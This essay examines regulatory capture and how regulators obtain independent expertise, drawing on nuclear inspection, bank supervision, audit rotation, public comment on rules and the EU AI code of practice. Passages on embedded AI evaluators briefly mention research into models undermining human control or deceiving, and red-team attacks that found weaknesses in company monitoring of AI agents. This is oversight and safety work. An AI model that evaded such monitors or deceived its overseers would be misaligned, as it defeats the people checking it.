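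At least in the 1990s, few inspectors stayed long enough for the limit to matter. In November 1997, resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years, and senior resident inspectors for 2.1 years. During the previous financial year, 39 inspectors, or 22% of the total, had left the programme. The GAO estimated that many of those on site were still learning the plant, so the NRC had more reason to worry about inexperience than about inspectors growing too close to the firms.

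The latest increase, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), was also made for recruitment reasons. Hanson (2025), one of the commissioners who approved it, pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that inspectors live in the communities around their plants and that the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. Neither document contains evidence about how three more years will affect objectivity. Callan believed that the five-year limit had helped, but he had no measurements either.

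Besides the time limit, the NRC (2022) says it discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with people who work there. Under the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a manual for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities, inspectors spend at least a week a year at another site, a promotion does not restart the ten-year limit, and inspectors should not normally return to the same facility later. A new inspector typically overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months, although this is often impossible when someone leaves suddenly.

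Some of these safeguards are easy to lose when staff are short. Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports that the NRC got a red rating, the worst, on its measure of whether reactor inspectors gain varied experience. Aird attributes the rating to a government shutdown and expects it to recover.

The NRC is also cutting back visits by outside teams. It has told its staff to hold one large engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, and to train resident inspectors to take over some work from visiting specialists. It justifies the wider cuts by arguing that some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. That may be right, but together with the longer limit, the cuts will make a plant's safety depend more on the judgement of two people who may have been there for a decade.

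### Supervisors inside the banks

Large banks also have supervisors who work in their offices for years. In 2009, after the financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led a review of supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Staff told his team that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked for problems less aggressively and did not follow them up forcefully. Supervisors had a reason to avoid arguments because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information.

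One person told Beim's team that they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that is typical, limiting postings to several years acts much too late. Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their own bosses, and moving them to another bank would not fix that. The review relied on interviews and had no comparison group of supervisors with shorter postings, so it cannot show how much of the deference came from long postings.

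Another approach is to keep supervisors assigned to the same bank but move their offices out of its building. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, planned to do this for large banks, but its new head dropped the plan in December 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

The failure of two large banks in March 2023 renewed debate about rotation. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) compared rotation at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve and the OCC move people in comparable lead roles every five years. The FDIC has a five-year rule for the examiners who lead work at a bank, but not for its "case managers", who are the bank's main contact and review the examiners' reports.

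Examiners at two of the four banks that the GAO selected for interviews said managers had changed or deleted important findings without asking them. Examiners also described informal, possibly inappropriate meetings between case managers and banks. The GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating the case managers of its largest banks.

The FDIC disagreed, arguing that case managers are a defence against capture because they work in regional offices and check the work of examiners who see the bank every day. It also objected that some findings seemed to rest on interviews with individual examiners. Both points have some force. The GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, so it could not give the FDIC the details it needed to respond. But a case manager who deals with the same bank for ten years can grow close to it without working on site.

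According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the FDIC had still not acted on rotation by June 2026. But it had adopted another GAO recommendation, a procedure requiring managers to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to its findings.

### What happens after a change

The best field evidence on rotation comes from company audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, limits the partner who leads a public company's audit and the partner who reviews it to five years in a row. SEC rules then keep both away from that client for another five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. The comparison with regulators is imperfect because companies pay the firms that audit them.

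Researchers disagree about whether audits get worse just after a change of audit partner. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found that American companies' financial reporting was worse in the first two years under a new partner than in the last two under the old one. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used data from the American audit regulator and found little change in either direction. Quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and a new partner brought little benefit. Audit teams worked more hours early in a partner's term, which suggests that audit firms spend more to stop quality from falling.

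Results from China are more encouraging. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in a new partner's first year and in the old partner's last year. The prospect of a successor looking through the files can explain the last-year increase, whereas ties to the client cannot, since the relationship was longest then.

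In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a bank in Argentina that reassigned its loan officers every three years. As a move approached, officers' reports on borrowers became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers' careers suffered less if they reported a bad loan themselves than if a successor found it.

Rotation can improve decisions even before anyone moves, provided the successor can spot what the last person missed. A loan officer can probably do that from the borrower's payment record, but an engineer new to a complicated product may not be able to.

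### When only a few people understand the technology

Suppose a regulator has six engineers who can assess an advanced product, and three firms make it. The regulator assigns two engineers to each firm for at most four years. If it takes a year to learn how a firm works, the engineers spend a quarter of their time learning, which is equivalent to losing one and a half of the six. With a two-year limit, the loss would be three.

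The timing of the moves matters too. If both engineers at a firm move together, the firm spends one year in every four under a team that is still learning. If they take turns, with one moving every two years, the engineer who stays always has at least two years' experience of the firm. Staggering the moves costs nothing extra, but the engineer who stays will probably pass on their opinion of the firm along with their knowledge of how it works.

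When an agency moves its engineers from overseeing one firm to overseeing another, they keep most of their technical knowledge. They may even gain some, because someone who has seen how one firm runs a test is harder to mislead about another's. But rotation does little to reduce their loyalty to the industry as a whole or their hope of a job at one of the firms. It also requires several similar firms. The FAA could not move an engineer from Boeing to another American maker of large airliners, because Boeing is the only one.

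With a second reviewer, the expert stays in place and someone else checks the decision. The reviewer needs to know enough to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but doesn't need years of experience with the firm. However, the reviewer may see only the expert's summary, which can be as selective as a firm's own submission. Reviewers therefore need the original test results, and it would help if they sometimes repeated an assessment from the beginning without knowing the expert's conclusion.

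A regulator with few experts may do better to keep its engineers in place for longer and rotate the managers who can overrule them. In the disputes over the 737 MAX's rudder cable and the 787's lightning protection, managers overruled the FAA's engineers. The FDIC examiners also complained about their superiors. A manager needs less detailed knowledge of any one firm than an engineer does, so the regulator would lose less by moving a manager.

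## Can a regulator get expertise that does not depend on the industry?

Most people who understand a new technology work for the firms that make it, so a regulator that wants more experts has to compete with those firms for staff or borrow theirs. An expert's independence from the industry depends on who pays them, who decides what they can see and who decides what they can publish. An expert can be independent in one of these respects but not the others.

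| Source | Who usually pays | Who controls access to the firm's information | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees | The firm, unless the law compels it to cooperate | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |
| Advisory panels | Often the members' own employers | Industry members, who choose what to share | The panel, or the body it advises |
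| Academics | Universities and grants, some from industry | The firm | The academics, unless a contract limits them |
| People on loan from firms (secondees) | The firm, the regulator or both | The secondees, who may still owe the firm secrecy | The regulator |
| Evaluators working inside companies | Donors, or the company | The company | The evaluators, within the terms they agreed |
| Legal powers to demand data | Taxpayers | The regulator | The regulator, within trade-secret rules |

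Legal powers bring in data but not people who can interpret it, so a regulator needs them as well as experts.

A reviewer's independence may depend more on whether the payer can stop paying than on who the payer is. Von Knebel notes that fees from drug companies fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work, and that approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals after approval have increased. This does not show that reviewers became lenient to please the companies, because Congress introduced the fees to speed up reviews, and faster reviews may miss more problems. A drug company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a reviewer, whereas a company that hires its own evaluator can choose a different one next year.

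### Congress's own experts

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and gave it public money and its own staff. At the time, members had few technical advisers and relied heavily on the agencies and companies whose projects they were supposed to judge. OTA's board included six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and could subpoena documents and witnesses.

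The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million in 1995, its last year. By then it had produced about 750 reports, on subjects including acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence. For a major study, the staff assembled an outside panel that could include companies, academics and campaigners. The panel criticised the drafts, but the staff wrote the report and were responsible for it, so industry could supply information without controlling the conclusion. Reports usually compared several policies rather than recommending one, which made them easier for both parties to use.

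The Office of Technology Assessment closed because it lost political support. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they started with Congress's own budget. Critics complained that the office's reports often took more than a year and overlapped with the work of other bodies. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since the 1980s, when its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

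The GAO took over part of the work, producing technology assessments from 2002 and setting up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. A team inside a large audit office is harder to close than a small agency with one job. But Congress still funds the team, so an industry that cannot influence the experts can lobby the politicians who control their budget.

### What the AI institutes can demand

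Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body that studies advanced AI models. The EU body can legally compel companies to cooperate, while the other two have worked through voluntary agreements.

| Body | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with the developer |
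| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | A small team inside the national standards agency | By agreement with the developer |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million at its launch (2024) | 140 planned at its launch, including lawyers and policy staff | By law, with fines for refusal |

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough, or it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model itself and require access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

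The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives the office grounds to evaluate it. The office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers are recent, so there is little evidence yet of how they work. Even with strong legal powers, officials can request a test's results only if they know the test exists.

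The British institute has less legal power but has tried harder to recruit specialists. In 2025 it advertised technical posts paying up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service rates. The American scale for senior scientific posts stops at $228,000. Von Knebel recommends comparing public salaries with industry salaries and raising them for specialised posts. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost a regulator $10 million a year, as much as Congress allotted the entire American institute in 2024.

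Public bodies can also draw on private evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so public and private expertise are not sharply separated.

### Sandboxes, secondments and councils

Von Knebel's policy brief examines several ways for regulators to learn from industry and concludes that each solves only part of the problem.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out new products under supervision, with some rules relaxed. The UK Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the approach in 2016. Officials see a product in use, and companies learn early whether it is acceptable. But a sandbox can cost a six-figure sum or more to run, and the companies that take part may get special treatment. When the sandbox ends, the regulator can lose much of what it learned. Von Knebel recommends using sandboxes to develop tests that staff can keep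 using after the companies have left.

Secondments bring people from industry into government for a limited time. Singapore sends civil servants to private companies as well, and Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. Von Knebel thinks secondments can build expertise, particularly when they are explicitly meant to teach permanent staff.

SEC accountants' bias towards their old firms' clients was strongest during a period that would cover an entire two-year secondment, which is a reason for caution about using secondees. Secondees also usually know where they will work next, which patent examiners had to guess. It would be safer for secondees to explain how the technology works and train permanent staff, while others decide the cases that affect the secondees' employer.

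Advisory councils are quick and cheap to set up and can combine several kinds of knowledge, but whoever chooses the members can tilt the advice. Von Knebel cites the expert group that wrote ethics guidelines for the EU, in which only four of the 52 members were ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and industry representatives welcomed the more positive result. The shortage of ethicists does not prove that industry controlled the group, because the other 48 members did not all come from companies. The loss of the red lines is better evidence of industry control, although some members may have honestly thought them unwise.

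Von Knebel recommends using several of these methods at once, so that a regulator never relies on just one, and checking regularly who took part and what influence they had. Combining methods would help if they brought in different people's views, but the regulator would still be relying on one source if the same three companies supplied the secondees, filled the council and used the sandbox.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

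In 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The argument for this is that testing a finished model comes too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do harm inside the company long before release, and that safety depends partly on how the company monitors it. An outsider who receives only the final model can't see that earlier harm or how the company monitors the model.

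Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

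OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

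| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Broad access helps evaluators find problems they did not know to look for. A fixed scope can keep them away from an awkward subject |
| Length | Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce | A short stay leaves less time for friendships, but the evaluators need the company's consent to return |
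| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | A redaction can remove the evidence behind a finding. A delay can keep bad news quiet until after a release |
| Openness about limits | METR can disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work | Readers can judge how much to trust the result |

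METR's early work at Anthropic shows what close access can add. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Nobody with access to only the public report could have compared the two versions.

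The same work also shows how much a company can withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The October announcement describes a right to narrow redactions, but in this assessment the company could remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but withholding the information also protects a commercial advantage, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more for any particular deletion.

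Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that transparency matters more in AI than in an established field because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. An evaluator therefore has to make a judgement rather than check a company against a standard, and other researchers can challenge that judgement only if they can see the evidence.

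According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not hiding a known result, but a regulator with legal powers could have insisted on finishing the check.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Taking no payment removes one kind of dependence, but a job offer can create another. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

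### When a company can end the arrangement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors are there by law, and even they deferred too much to the banks, according to David Beim's review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors.

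METR has been unusually open about these pressures. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and any of them could have dropped out without METR telling the public. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but by METR's account it was also considering the companies' goodwill.

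If evaluators need AI companies' permission to get access, oversight could weaken even if every evaluator stayed honest. Suppose ten groups evaluate AI companies, five of them strict and five lenient. Each year a strict group has a 20% chance of losing its access, and a lenient one has a 5% chance. After five years, on average, 1.6 of the strict groups and 3.9 of the lenient ones would remain. Strict groups would make up about 30% of the total, down from half, although no group had changed its standards. New groups that wanted access would also notice that lenient groups had kept it more often.

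So far, the record at Anthropic does not fit this pattern. In a May review, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. Voluntary access has exposed problems at OpenAI too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents.

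These results are encouraging, but they come from roughly the first year, when companies had promised openness and were under pressure to prove it. A harder test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a valuable product. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

### Two interested parties instead of one neutral expert

A regulator that cannot find a neutral expert could listen to two partisan experts on opposing sides, as a court does. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a formal case for this in 1999. They argued that someone who has to look for evidence on both sides has little reason to complete the search, because two findings that cancel out leave the decision unchanged.

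Suppose a regulator plans to approve a product under its standard conditions. It would tighten them if it received evidence of unusual danger, relax them if it received evidence of unusual safety, and keep them if it received both. The regulator cannot see how hard an investigator searches, so it pays the investigator $10,000 if the evidence changes its decision. Each search takes $2,000 of work and has a 50% chance of success.

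An investigator who searches only for danger can expect to earn $5,000. One who searches for both danger and safety changes the decision only if exactly one search succeeds, which also happens half the time. The second search therefore costs $2,000 without raising the investigator's expected earnings.

Now suppose the regulator hires an advocate for each side and pays $10,000 to whichever moves the decision their way. An advocate wins if their search succeeds and the other advocate's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. Each can expect $2,500 for $2,000 of work, so both search, and the regulator still pays $5,000 on average.

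This advantage depends on paying for results. An official on a fixed salary who cares about the right answer may do both searches anyway, and a manager can ask to see the work. The argument also assumes that both sides can find evidence. If the advocate for danger has no access to the firm's records, the chance of success might fall from 50% to 5%. The search would then be worth only $250, so the advocate would not do it, and the regulator would hear from only one side.

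AI regulation often lacks two opposing sides with equal access to information. Rival developers could expose each other's exaggerations, but they cannot see how the others train their models, and all of them may prefer light testing rules. Campaign groups may want stricter rules but have even less access. A legal right to a developer's data would help opponents challenge its claims, if they could also afford analysts.

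The regulator must then decide who is right, which is hard when its officials cannot follow the argument, as with banks' risk models before the financial crisis. Informants on opposing sides can save a small neutral staff much of the work of finding information, but someone on that staff still has to understand it.

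## Does wider consultation on new rules reduce industry's influence?

A regulator that hears mainly from industry can ask everyone else for their views before it makes a rule. American agencies have to do this for most new rules, but Rossi and Stack (2023) point out in *Representative Rulemaking* that an open invitation leaves each group to decide whether to take part. As a result, industry dominates most rulemakings, and in many no citizen or public interest group takes part at all.

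### Where influence enters

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, people typically have 30 to 90 days to send written comments on a proposed rule, according to EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated an agency's duty to respond to comments as part of checking whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it as a separate procedural requirement.

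The comment period is only one of the chances to influence a rule.

| Stage | What a firm can do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | Supply data, meet staff, offer draft text | Often nothing, because the agency doesn't have to record these contacts |
| Comment period | Send detailed objections that the agency must answer | The comments, which agencies usually post online |
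| White House review of major rules | Lobby the officials who review the agency's draft | A list of meetings, but not everything people said |
| After the final rule | Ask the agency to reconsider, or sue and negotiate a settlement | The lawsuit, but usually not the negotiations |

The stage before a proposal is published matters most if the agency has largely made up its mind by the time it publishes. A court can make the agency publish a new proposal and take comments again if the final rule departs too far from the original proposal, so staff try to settle the main questions early. Groups that wait for the comment period may then be arguing about a nearly finished rule. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared the comment process to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that really happens elsewhere.

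### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) tested this idea by following 90 EPA rules from the first recorded contacts to revisions made years after publication. It is the full version of Wagner's preliminary count of the agency's contacts with industry. Before proposing each rule, the EPA recorded an average of 170 contacts with industry. About half concerned the agency's own requests for information. The remaining 84 were informal contacts, 120 times as many as public interest groups had.

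The EPA had a good reason to talk to companies. The law required it to base its pollution limits on the cleanest plants in each industry, and the companies knew how those plants worked. One official said the agency consulted them early "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

During the comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments on each rule and public interest groups sent 2.4. Industry commented more on rules that would cost the economy over $100 million a year, but public interest groups did not.

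The EPA discussed about 22 significant issues per rule in its published explanations, and it made changes on 13 of them. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments also had more weakening changes (a correlation of 0.56).

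These figures show that companies took part far more than anyone else, but they are weaker evidence of how much influence companies had. The EPA seldom named the people who asked for a change, so Wagner and her colleagues assumed that every request to weaken a rule came from industry. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, and nobody measured how much each change mattered. The EPA may also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to bargain, or companies may have pointed out real mistakes.

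Public interest groups had more effect on when the EPA acted than on what it decided. The agency issued 66 of the 90 rules under court-ordered deadlines, probably because environmental groups had sued it for being late. Such lawsuits are cheap and almost always succeed. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the lawsuits may also have weakened the rules, because a rushed agency depends even more on the companies that have the information.

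The EPA later revised about 70% of the rules, mostly without inviting comments. At least 20 rules drew a lawsuit or a formal request to reconsider. Industry acted alone on nine of these, public interest groups acted alone on four, and both were involved in the other seven. Participation was much closer to balanced than in the earlier stages, but the public records probably miss many settlements.

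A settlement can undo the results of a consultation. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups commented on an earlier EPA rule on wood preservatives, but only three groups took part in the court case that followed. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes during the rulemaking but stayed out of the case, and the settlement reversed some of those changes.

### Do comments change rules?

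The best-known evidence that business comments matter more than others is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business comments influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with business's share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that share averaged more than 57%, compared with 6% for public interest groups.

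Business comments may succeed because they contain information officials can use. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which individuals mostly joined mass campaigns whose comments contained little new information, while organised interests sent very long comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit. An agency can learn from ten thousand copies of the same letter that people care about a rule, but not whether a filter still works at 300 degrees. *Policy Influence* finds little evidence that mass campaigns help the groups that organise them, although groups may run these campaigns only when they already expect to lose.

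*When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. The agencies agreed to more than half of the requests to clarify wording, but to a much smaller share of the requests to change policy. Counting changes can therefore overstate a consultation's influence.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) avoided some of this problem by looking at individual requirements, such as a deadline or a duty to report. They used AI models to extract more than 12,000 requirements from proposed EPA rules and match them with public comments. The EPA revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others.

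This difference may arise because some rules both attract more comments and change more. Within the same rule, heavily discussed requirements were not clearly more likely to change than others. Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement also made no clear difference. Most revisions were to requirements that no commenter in the data had mentioned.

The EPA may have made those revisions after private contacts or on reflection. But the data probably also miss many detailed comments from companies. More than half of the comments sent to the EPA consist only of an attached file, yet only 1,634 of the 70,075 comments Fan and Yao analysed were of this kind.

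Private lobbying can continue after the comment period, when the White House reviews an agency's draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Businesses may lobby mainly on rules they expect to change anyway, so the study does not prove that lobbying caused the difference. But it suggests that balancing the written comments would not be enough to balance the whole process.

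Companies also lose some disputes over new rules. *Failure to Capture* examines a 2015 rule on rail tank cars carrying flammable liquids and finds several limits on business influence. It concludes that businesses do not routinely have anything close to systematic control over rulemaking. A study of one prominent rule can show that such limits exist, but not how well they work on the obscure rules that Wagner worried about.

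Groups with little money may do better by choosing their allies carefully than by collecting signatures. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisations. For example, an official may take agreement between a hospital association and a patients' group more seriously because the two often disagree.

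### Who supplies the evidence on AI?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses' comments on American AI policy contained less evidence than other commenters' did, which counts against the idea that companies win by supplying the most evidence. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After they removed mass-campaign letters and more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, 2,664 remained. Businesses had sent 709, more than any other type of commenter.

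The researchers used an AI model to find every source the comments cited, and compared comments of equal length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that businesses cited. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.

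| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited much more research than businesses did. According to the paper's abstract, all three groups also cited significantly more legal sources, but the detailed results support this only for civil society groups. Trade associations also cited far more law than individual businesses did. These associations often represent the same businesses, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

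About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and no group relied on them significantly more than the others. Commenters of every type also cited their own organisation's work. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. A regulator assessing whether evidence is independent would therefore learn more from checking who produced each source than from the type of organisation that sent the comment.

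Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is reasonable for the comments they studied, but comparing comments at equal length leaves out the part of Wagner's theory that concerns the total volume of material. Suppose a company sends 40 pages that cite 20 sources, and a university sends five pages that cite six. The university cites more per page, but the company has given officials eight times as much to read and answer.

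Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. Officials may learn more from a company's description of its own unpublished safety tests than from a comment with 30 footnotes. The researchers removed supplementary attachments, where a company might put such data. In a survey they cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a comment can include without citations.

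Because civil society groups cite many kinds of sources, the paper also calls them "honest brokers", who widen a policymaker's options. But a group can cite court cases, government reports and research papers that all support the same position. The study did not record which policies the comments favoured or how they used their sources.

It also did not measure influence. Many of the 40 consultations have not led to any regulation, so there was often no final rule to compare with the comments. Companies could still have had more influence through meetings, or because officials trusted them more.

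An agency may discuss a comment at length without changing the rule. Tran and her colleagues summarise Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

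Love's finding suggests that companies don't get everything they ask for in a long comment. It fits better with Wagner's point that companies' objections take up an agency's time even when the agency rejects them. The remaining third is an uncertain measure of success, because an agency may already have planned a change that a commenter requested.

### Europe's code of practice for AI models

The European Union tried a more active form of consultation when it prepared a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The voluntary code sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI companies, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society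 organisations.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. Participants then joined four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most serious risks. The companies that make the models also had their own workshop on 23 October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The experts used both the general consultation and this workshop to write the first draft, which they published on 14 November. A second draft followed on 19 December and a third in March 2025.

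The companies continued to have separate access. When it published the third draft, the European Commission (2025) said that AI companies and representatives of member states would have dedicated workshops. The experts also planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions.

There is a case for meeting the companies separately, since they have to carry out the code's requirements and know which ones are practical. But separate meetings can give them far more speaking time. If 1,000 people share a two-hour meeting equally, each gets about seven seconds, while ten companies sharing a meeting of the same length get 12 minutes each.

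In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that companies had used this access to weaken the code. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relied on interviews with insiders and an analysis of lobbying papers, according to the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). The council, which had taken part in the process, also called it flawed. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the report said had privileged access. The American government was also pressing the Commission. Its mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

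The campaigners also said that consultancies hired by the Commission to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they took this complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had failed to respond when they raised the matter. In its announcements, the Commission emphasised how many people had taken part and described each draft as a work in progress that reflected their views, but this does not answer the complaint about unequal access.

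Some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft code was "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and the member states had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Several people who had helped draft the Act also pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken it. They knew what legislators had intended, though they also had a stake in defending their own work.

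The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups had mostly called the drafts too restrictive, while civil society and safety groups had called the experts too deferential to companies. Complaints from both sides do not prove the code was balanced, because each side gains from complaining whatever the draft contains.

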